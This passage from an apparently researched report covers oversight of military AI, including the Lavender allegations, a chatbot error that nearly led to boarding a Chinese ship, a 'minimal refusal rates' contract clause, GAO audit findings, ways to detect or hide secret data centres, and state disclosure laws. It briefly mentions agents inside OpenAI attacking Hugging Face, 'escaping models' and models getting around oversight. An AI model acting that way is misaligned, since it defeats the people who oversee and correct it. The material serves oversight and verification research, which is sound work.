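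Secrecy also varies within government. A separate part of US law, Title 50, generally governs covert action and much of the work of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Fortune (2026), covert actions are largely hidden from the public and require a formal finding by the president. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said that the company's Pentagon contract does not cover such work by the intelligence agencies, so the public can learn little from that contract about how those agencies use AI.

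A foreign government that detects a rival's AI misbehaving may not announce it either. Hugging Face had customers to warn and good reason to publish, but a foreign intelligence service might prefer to hide how it noticed, or to leave the fault in place and exploit it. It might instead publicize the incident to embarrass its rival, and outsiders would then have to decide whether to believe the claim.

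### Does military AI lack corrective pressure?

Sullivan, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point who writes in a personal capacity, argues that armed forces also lack the pressures that make civilian organisations correct faulty AI. He starts from *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, held back by cautious institutions, regulation and the cost of fitting it into existing work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat military AI as an exception. Sullivan's argument for why it is one has four steps:

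1. Civilian organisations pay for their AI's mistakes. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, and job applicants sue over a discriminatory hiring tool.
2. The costs of military mistakes fall mostly on others, such as taxpayers who fund a failed project or civilians near a target.
3. Competition with other armed forces rewards early adoption. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for a review of the funding of exercises that fail to "meaningfully incorporate" AI.
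4. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the results. Parts of that same strategy are in classified annexes.

So the people who decide to use a faulty system may neither suffer from its mistakes nor hear about them from anyone else.

The second step is too strong for some kinds of failure. An armed force suffers when its AI mistakes its own troops for the enemy or its drones miss, so it will want to fix those failures. In Ukraine, Sullivan's own example, a government-backed programme lets foreign companies test weapons at the front and receive performance data almost at once. Sullivan cites it to show, correctly, that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk of failure, but it also gives manufacturers faster feedback than makers of many civilian products get. That feedback shows whether a weapon works, but is less likely to show whether it harmed the wrong people, especially on the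 enemy's side of the front.

Consumers can also put market pressure on classified work when the supplier has ordinary customers. After OpenAI agreed in late February 2026 to supply classified networks, ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 per cent within days, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. The company and the Pentagon soon agreed to adjust the contract in response to the backlash over domestic surveillance, as Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported. But customers could react only because they had read about the deal. They could not have reacted to an undisclosed failure on a classified network, and a specialist arms company has no consumer app for them to delete.

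### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published the best-known allegations about a military AI system, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and some recalled spending about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

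Almost two years later, Sullivan wrote that the performance of Lavender and a second system, Habsora, was still unknown and hotly debated. He reported that such tools helped the army go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. To test the allegation of widespread error, an investigator would need the list of people marked and reliable evidence of who they were. The army holds the list, and the evidence may no longer exist for many of the dead.

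Sullivan adds that accuracy would not settle the argument about harm. The law of war allows a strike on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and it applies this test to each strike separately. A system that found many more lawful targets could therefore lead to many more civilian deaths without a single illegal strike. Investigators who looked only for errors would miss those deaths.

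### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

A more recent case became public in much more detail. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The underlying intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot used open sources and secret signals intelligence (from intercepted communications), and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

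Officers treated the report like any other, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials took a closer look at the report. They found that an analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

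The public learned of this on 18 September, when CNN published Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). They had four unnamed sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war". According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, all four said the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two described the preparations for boarding. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Dozens of outlets could repeat CNN's account without adding evidence, so the case still depends on what those four sources said.

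CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. Accounts of CNN's report differ on how the secret material reached the chatbot. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes the analyst feeding it in, while Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the system combining open sources with intelligence from government databases. If the system could search those databases itself, it was probably a government tool. If the analyst pasted secrets into a commercial product, the episode was also a security breach. Whether the tool was commercial or government-run may matter less for accuracy, since a former senior official told CNN that internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as Hindustan Times reported.

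The chatbot made an error and the analyst passed it on, which is closer to careless use of AI than to a system pursuing its own goals. The military detected the error and traced its source just in time, but the public learned of it only through a leak. If "spring" means March to May, that was between 110 and 201 days after the event, roughly as long as Google took to confirm the Gemini hacks. The delay can't yet be measured for any similar incident whose witnesses have kept quiet.

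The public does not know what made the officials look more closely. If a rule required them to check the sources behind any report before an armed boarding, that safeguard may work again, but if one person happened to be suspicious, the military was lucky. CNN's sources said there is no single government-wide standard for checking information produced by AI, which makes luck more plausible. One of them also said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The public has no details of those errors, so it cannot tell how serious they were.

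If the operation had gone ahead, China would probably have protested, and the world would have known about the boarding within hours. The search party would have found no nuclear components, and most people would have blamed bad intelligence, as they have after many earlier mistakes. The report looked like the work of a human analyst, so neither the crew nor the Chinese government could have traced the error to a chatbot. If the military had only watched the ship for a few weeks, there might have been no public event.

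### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The ship incident became public because sources talked about it. The public can also obtain documents through freedom of information law, although officials decide what to black out. The Intercept sued the government with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's contracts with the four AI companies. One document, labelled P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

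OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this language became part of their agreement. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the document appears to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the company rejected the language and the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson says the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI. The Pentagon's statement does not rule out an expired contract, but OpenAI's denial also covers the past.

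There is evidence against the denials. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A separate page that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day. When The Intercept asked whether the document was the final version, a government lawyer said it was, then told the reporters a few hours later to disregard that answer. Days later the lawyer said it was not final and promised the correct document, without giving a date.

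OpenAI and the Pentagon know what they signed, and government offices sometimes release the wrong file. But both also have a reason to deny an embarrassing clause, and either could have strengthened its denial by publishing the final wording. A later version of the contract, dated 27 February, has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The Intercept also has a stake, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the language, so the request is well established, but it is not clear whether OpenAI ever accepted it.

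The phrase could mean several things. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, interprets it as little or no safeguarding. A milder reading is possible, because the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise airstrikes, which would limit its use to an air force. OpenAI says it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. A journalist could test a public model by asking it a few hundred questions and counting the refusals, but nobody outside the government and its suppliers can do that here.

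The documents also show how hard it is to draw conclusions from redacted records. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February contract. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, which may include one.

### What cleared overseers can see

Members of Congress, inspectors general (watchdogs inside government departments) and military testers can have access that journalists lack. Senator Mark Warner, for instance, spoke publicly about a test in which the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos to probe its own classified networks, evidently for weaknesses. Partial disclosure can create false cases as well as reveal real ones. Social media users turned Warner's remark into a claim that an AI had hacked the NSA, which Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t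 hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* corrected.

The fullest recent public evidence on internal oversight comes from GAO. A Senate committee report called for the review, which GAO published on 14 October 2026 as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Officials told the auditors that the Defense Department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO surveyed officials about ten of them, including systems that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

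| Answer | Officials, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| The system's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

The first answer is partly reassuring, because a team that has identified a risk has at least looked for one. The third is the most relevant to hidden misconduct. If nobody monitors a system after deployment, the military may not detect a fault that develops in the field, in which case there will be nothing to leak or declassify. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and their officials may not have settled the question of monitoring yet.

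The survey is too small to describe the whole department. It covers less than 3 per cent of the reported uses, and GAO selected them. Even in a random sample, three answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 7 to 65 per cent. The review also concerned guidance and oversight, so it does not replace a search of the systems' records for incidents.

The principles themselves are fairly weak. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo and lack the force of a department instruction. The January 2026 strategy also changed what "responsible AI" means. According to GAO, the term now includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A project could follow that part of the policy by removing a restriction its supplier had imposed for safety.

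In February 2026, the office responsible for the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

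The department's response to earlier reviews has been mixed. It carried out a recommendation to strengthen its AI strategy, and GAO confirmed that the changes were enough. But by September 2025, it had sent GAO no further information on a recommendation to set a timetable for identifying its AI workforce. The department's inspector general made two recommendations in its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* governance and purchasing, which it published with redactions. By publication, the inspector general had verified that the department had completed one, and the department had agreed to act on the other. The overseers have some influence, at least over plans and procedures.

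It is harder to tell how well they catch misconduct. These reviews deal with strategy, staffing and purchasing, and the one detailed account of a military AI failure came from anonymous sources. Three days after CNN published that account, Warner and two other senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote that "recent events" had made them worry that agencies were putting speed ahead of governance. The passage that Military Times quotes does not name the events. The senators may have had classified briefings on failures unknown to the public, or they may have only read news reports. An overseer who investigates a classified incident usually has to keep the result classified too, so the public cannot tell whether oversight is strict or absent.

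### The case for secrecy

Some of this secrecy has good reasons. An opponent that knows which features a targeting system relies on can disguise its vehicles to avoid detection. Publishing the intelligence behind the ship report could have revealed which communications the United States can intercept. The results of the NSA's test would help anyone trying to break into its networks.

These reasons apply more strongly to methods than to outcomes. CNN reported, without identifying the intercepted communications, that a chatbot had misread a ship's cargo and that officials had nearly acted on the error. The Pentagon could have published the same information. It might reply that admitting to a planned boarding would have damaged relations with China during a war, a serious concern that weakens with time. The government also redacted parts of the AI contracts to protect the companies' confidential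 business information, which may be legitimate but is separate from national security.

### Evidence from relatively open states

Nearly everything known about the conduct of military AI comes from countries with a relatively free press. American reporters found officials willing to talk about the ship, and the contracts became public through a freedom of information law. Congress has its own auditors, and Israeli journalists broke the Lavender story despite military censorship.

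Much less is known about China. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024, describing what it wanted to buy. These documents are good evidence of the army's priorities, and they show that even a secretive military leaves public traces when it needs suppliers. But they would not record a false intelligence report or a cancelled operation. If a Chinese analyst had made the same mistake about an American ship, the public would have had no comparable way to find out. Whether or not the American and Israeli armed forces are unusually careless, a list of known military AI failures will therefore make them look that way.

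## Could a large secret AI project be found by its physical traces?

A large AI project needs chips, a building, electricity and cooling, which other people may notice even if a government forbids its officials to talk to reporters. Most of the research on finding these traces comes from people planning for an international treaty to limit AI development. Under such a treaty, each side would want to know that the other had no undeclared data centres, meaning computing sites whose existence or AI use the operator has hidden from those entitled to know. No such treaty exists, so many of the inspection rights the researchers discuss do not exist either.

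### The power calculation

Electricity use is the easiest trace to quantify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The figure depends on which equipment is counted. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the 100,000 chips alone at about 70 MW and the whole cluster, including servers and network equipment, at about 150 MW.

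Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW, enough to run roughly 7,700 H100 chips. A site with 100,000 of these chips would need about 13 times that capacity, and a determined government could investigate 500 sites one by one. It could not do the same for sites with 1,000 chips, because thousands or tens of thousands of data centres use more than 1 MW.

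The figure of 500 is itself uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the study behind it, from 2023, gave a range of 335 to 1,325 and probably missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. They also describe how a site becomes harder to recognise as it shrinks:

| H100s | Power at 1.3 kW each | Cooling equipment outside | Data centres worldwide of about this size or larger |
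|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

### Why training is easier to spot than use

Training a frontier model usually takes thousands of closely connected chips working together for weeks or months. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which would draw about 21 MW at roughly 1.3 kW per chip. Teague and colleagues note that the run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians have to reseat connectors and clean optical fibres by hand, so a secret training site needs staff and spare parts as well as power.

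An operator that downloads a finished model does not have to train one. It can run each copy on a separate small group of chips, in different buildings if necessary. Adapting a model with extra training usually takes far less computing than creating it. An operator that uses a hosted model, as GTG-1002 did, does not need its own data centre. Physical detection is therefore mainly useful against an organisation that secretly trains a leading model or runs one on a very large scale.

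Some of the research that goes into frontier models also uses too little hardware to be found reliably. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the technical innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than that of eight H100 chips, which together draw about 10 kilowatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, although researchers usually need many more chips to check that an idea still works in a large model.

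### Chip purchases

A secret frontier project would struggle to avoid buying chips from a few suppliers. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, only three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Manufacturers know their direct customers, and governments that control exports can see some of the sales.

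Outsiders can work out who owns most of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific companies, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller known companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips, so tracing ownership only loosely limits what someone could hide.

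A chip with no known owner may be in a secret project, but it may also belong to a small company that does not publish its purchases, or to an ordinary business that bought it from a smuggler. Knowing who owns a chip does not necessarily reveal what it is used for, because the owner may have rented it to someone else, who leaves no record of buying chips.

### Construction, and what satellites show

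Planning officials, neighbours and satellite companies can see a data centre going up. Epoch AI combines their evidence to map large AI data centres, mostly in the United States. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the team looks for sites in news reports, existing databases and building permits, then studies satellite images of them. The team counts the cooling units and fans outside each building, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. It uses the number and size of the fans to estimate the cooling capacity, then the power, and then the computing power and cost.

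Epoch warns that the real cooling capacity can be as much as double or as little as half its estimate, largely because a photograph does not show how fast the fans turn. A site estimated at 100 MW might therefore use 50 to 200 MW, enough for about 38,000 to 154,000 H100s. In November 2025, the sites on the map held an estimated 15 per cent of all the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch was looking for the largest sites and acknowledges that many smaller ones, below 100 MW, could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

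The 15 per cent is not a hidden site's chance of discovery, because Epoch had not tried to find every site and the owners of most of the sites it found were not hiding them. For example, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, which Epoch puts at 691 MW, is on the map with its owner's name and a construction timeline.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by an analyst who also worked on Epoch's map, tests what such images can show at two sites. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a new 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its claim was at best misleading.

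The second site was Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations there, and the analyst inferred from the size of a third that it could supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's later announcement. Aerial photographs had also shown 35 gas turbines at the site by April 2025, when xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Overhead images can reveal that a company is breaking a rule if the evidence is large and outdoors.

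In both cases, the address was known from the start. An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that identifies the project as a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. From above, a warehouse can look much like a data hall, a neighbouring substation may serve somebody else, and some of Amazon's designs have no clearly visible cooling equipment.

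Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about sites above 10 MW, which they consider mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them. They acknowledge that their evidence is thin. It comes from one small test, in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Recognising a data centre in a chosen image is also much easier than searching a country. As an invented example, if a program examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, investigators would have 1,000 false alarms to check, about twice the estimated number of real data centres above 10 MW. Any search on this scale would therefore need a very low error rate.

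### Electricity and heat

Power companies can see when a customer uses a large, nearly constant amount of electricity day and night, as a secret AI project might. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also do this, so a constant demand of 10 MW does not show that a customer is running AI. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW.

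A foreign observer would also need the power company's records, which a government hiding its own project would not hand over. An operator can avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on US naval ships produce from tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a navy has the technology to power a large cluster discreetly. Gas turbines are easier to obtain, but they are also easier to photograph, as xAI's were.

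A secret AI project would find it harder to avoid giving off heat than to avoid connecting to the grid. Scher and Thiergart suggest using infrared satellites to look for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature around the clock, though factories with night shifts might look similar. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging to future research. It mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across, which may be enough to pick out warm equipment on a roof.

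Water can hide heat well. Teague and colleagues calculated how much a data centre on the seabed would warm the sea above it:

temperature rise = heat output / (heat capacity of water × speed of current × width of site × depth of mixing)

If a 200 MW site 100 metres wide releases its heat into the sea, and the heat mixes through 10 metres of water, a current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the temperature rise to 0.3°C. Most open coastal waters move faster than that, and a 0.3°C rise is within the natural variation of sea surface temperature. A 150 MW site in a calm lake would warm the water by about 0.7°C to 2.4°C, which a satellite might detect.

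Underwater microphones would not solve the problem. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres of the site to pick up the hum of its transformers, so it would probably have to be inside the country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also hum at the same frequency.

### Specialised suppliers

An underwater site would be easier to notice during construction. Its operator would need strong sealed hulls, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar skills. The operator would also need a ship to lay the power cable. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables of the necessary size. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the shipyards. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is possible for a wealthy state but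 a poor way to hide, partly because repair crews would have to keep returning.

Suppliers on land give a weaker signal. Makers of specialised data centre parts, such as chillers, transformers and network equipment, keep sales records, but most of their customers are innocent. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 per cent of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI. An investigator who followed every large order of cooling equipment would mostly find ordinary websites and company databases. A secret project can also order through companies that already run ordinary data centres.

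### How researchers propose to find undeclared sites

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Chips come from fewer than 20 factories, and inspectors who found a data centre would have to check which chips were inside anyway. Governments would first make owners register their existing chips, then follow each new chip from the factory to its destination. Future chips could help prove their location by answering signals from servers at known locations, since the delay in the reply limits how far away a chip can be.

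Scher and Thiergart rate a chip registry, visual and infrared satellite searches and the tracing of money as highly feasible, and think each could be ready within a year. By "highly feasible" they mean that nobody needs to invent anything important first, so a highly feasible search could still miss a well-hidden site. They also assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and have low confidence in most of their ratings.

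*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six largely independent "layers" of checks. Three use either features inside chips or devices attached to them, so they mostly apply to chips that inspectors have already located. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and could also reveal a hidden site. Baker and colleagues think these three could start with little preparation, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

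They treat satellite images, suppliers' information and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, because each is limited in scope or easy to get around. Evading one method may still expose the operator to another. For example, an operator that puts its data centre underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build underwater, and that company's staff might reveal the project.

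Scher's catalogue of June 2026 lists 28 mechanisms for a slightly different problem, enforcing a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Eight of them target secret projects, and most of those eight depend on human sources, intelligence work or law enforcement. The closest to a physical search is an international warrant to inspect a suspected site at short notice. Members of the treaty that bans chemical weapons can already demand such inspections, but none ever has. Scher ranks the mechanisms by informally weighing their costs and benefits and gives no feasibility scores, but calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

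None of these researchers expects searching for buildings to be enough. Tracking chips is the most promising physical method, but it will work only if it starts before too many chips have gone missing. Millions of chips are already in use, and a registry that began today would have to rely on what owners report for some of them.

### Going underground, spreading out and using less power

A mine or a tunnel hides the building and gives its owner an excuse for the digging. Geologists' instruments can detect underground construction, and sensitive ones can pick up vibrations from pumps and fans, though dampers can reduce these. The instruments have to be nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. The operator also has to remove heat from the site, and the warm air or water has to come out somewhere.

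Teague and colleagues think an ordinary-looking industrial building is even easier to hide, because lorries can deliver the equipment in normal shipments and staff can come and go without raising questions. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if an operator actively conceals its work, nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest of these would be difficult to hide.

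An operator can also split the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, which together could train a model that needs 100,000. Each would use about 6.5 MW, and satellite detection seems to become unreliable below 10 MW. Google has already trained its Gemini models across more than one data centre, though under much easier conditions. Scher and Thiergart expect training across many distant sites to become practical, and think a state might accept a cost increase of perhaps 30 per cent.

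Spreading a project across sites also creates more places to find. If each of the 20 sites had a 5 per cent chance of discovery, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the chances were independent, the chance that somebody would find at least one would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. But investigators who found one site of 5,000 chips might learn nothing about the other 19, and its owner could claim that it was an ordinary data centre.

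Scher and Thiergart report that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If that continued, computing that takes 130 MW today would take about 32 MW after three years and 12 MW after five. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed to train a model, to about a third each year at the rate Stix and colleagues assumed. If both trends continued, a model that takes 130 MW to train today would take about 1.2 MW in three years (130 / (1.6 × 3)^3).

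This calculation assumes that both trends continue, that training takes the same length of time, and that the level of ability stays fixed. Leading developers have used the savings to build better models, and their data centres have grown. A secret project that tried to keep up with them would still need a very large site. One that aimed only for a particular dangerous ability would need a smaller site every year, so it would become harder to find even if methods of hiding did not improve.

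### Iraq and Natanz

Governments have searched for secret nuclear plants for decades, with better access and larger budgets than anyone has for finding data centres. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked its declared nuclear material, and they found none missing. Meanwhile, from the early 1980s, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors visited, in buildings they did not see.

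Foreign governments suspected that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and intercepted some of its purchases. In March 1990, British customs officers seized electrical parts suitable for nuclear detonators at Heathrow airport. But foreign governments largely missed Iraq's biggest enrichment effort, which used giant electromagnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few analysts expected anyone to revive it.

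The programme stayed hidden for most of a decade, until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations gave inspectors far wider powers. An Iraqi defector described the electromagnets, and in June inspectors photographed lorries carrying equipment away from a military site.

The public learned of the building at Natanz, in Iran, much sooner. Construction of the partly underground enrichment plant began in about 2001. On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced the location at a press conference in Washington and described the site as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December an American think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security, published commercial satellite images of the site and identified it as a probable enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. They later established that Iran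 had begun its enrichment programme in 1985, about 17 years before the announcement.

Foreign intelligence agencies may have known about Natanz before the exiles spoke. If so, part of the delay came from not disclosing the site. The public learned of it first from a human source, and satellite images then helped to explain what the source had found. In Iraq, too, physical evidence became much more useful once people knew where to look and had permission to go there.

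Whether AI would be easier or harder to find than these programmes depends on the trace. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth years later, while an operator that deletes its logs may leave no record of what its chips computed. But Iraq could build its electromagnets at home, whereas no country can yet produce leading AI chips without a long and conspicuous chain of suppliers. Scher considers AI research harder to detect overall, since only chips and data centres have a noticeable physical footprint and much research needs few of them. Iraq's choice of an old method also suggests that searching only for sites that look like today's data centres could miss a secret project.

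### What a building does not reveal

An analyst who finds an undeclared data centre and estimates its power correctly has some idea of how large a model the operator could train there. But the analyst still doesn't know whether the operator is training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. Epoch often cannot establish even which company uses a site on its map, because developers rent computing from cloud companies and sometimes keep the arrangement secret.

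Changes in power consumption might help distinguish training from everyday use, but Baker and colleagues consider such measurements too coarse to establish what a site is being used for. To learn more, inspectors would need access to the chips or the operator's records. Finding the building might help them get that access, since they would know where to go and whom to question.

A satellite could have photographed every data centre that OpenAI was using in July 2026 without showing that agents inside were attacking Hugging Face.

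## What do disclosure laws require for systems that are never released?

If a government cannot tell what an AI system is doing from the building that houses it, it can order the operator to report this. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require such reports for the most capable models. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, shares most of its wording with New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. The EU's AI Act covers many more uses of AI. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can comply with it.

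As of December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws with reporting duties in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. Incident reporting there starts on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier.

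| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with published frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties normally starting at 10^25 operations |
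| Internal use | A public framework, and confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same | Same | Under the code, a report to regulators on the model, including its use in building or overseeing other models |
| Incidents to report | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve injury or catastrophe | Same | Same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and some other serious harms, including cybersecurity breaches under the code |
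| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Does the public see incident reports? | No, only anonymised totals, first due in January 2027 | No, only anonymised totals, from 2028 | No, only anonymised totals, from 2029 | Not automatically |

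All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

### SB 53's reports on internal risk

SB 53's most detailed public disclosure requirement, the transparency report, does not apply to a model that stays inside the company. A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, but the Act defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, and excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Anthropic could therefore use Model 2 heavily among its own staff without having to publish a report on it.

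Large developers have two duties that cover internal use of their models. Their published safety framework must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. In New York, a different schedule needs the regulator's agreement.

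The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to know what they contain. The legislature's stated reason is that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but lawmakers dropped this during negotiations after companies fiercely opposed it.

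Transformer also reports that one AI Science Advisor reviews the summaries. If a summary described something alarming, the advisor could alert the attorney general, but neither the advisor nor the governor could use SB 53 to make the company stop. The Act expressly lets the office send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. This provision does not mention the summaries of internal risk, although New York's version does.

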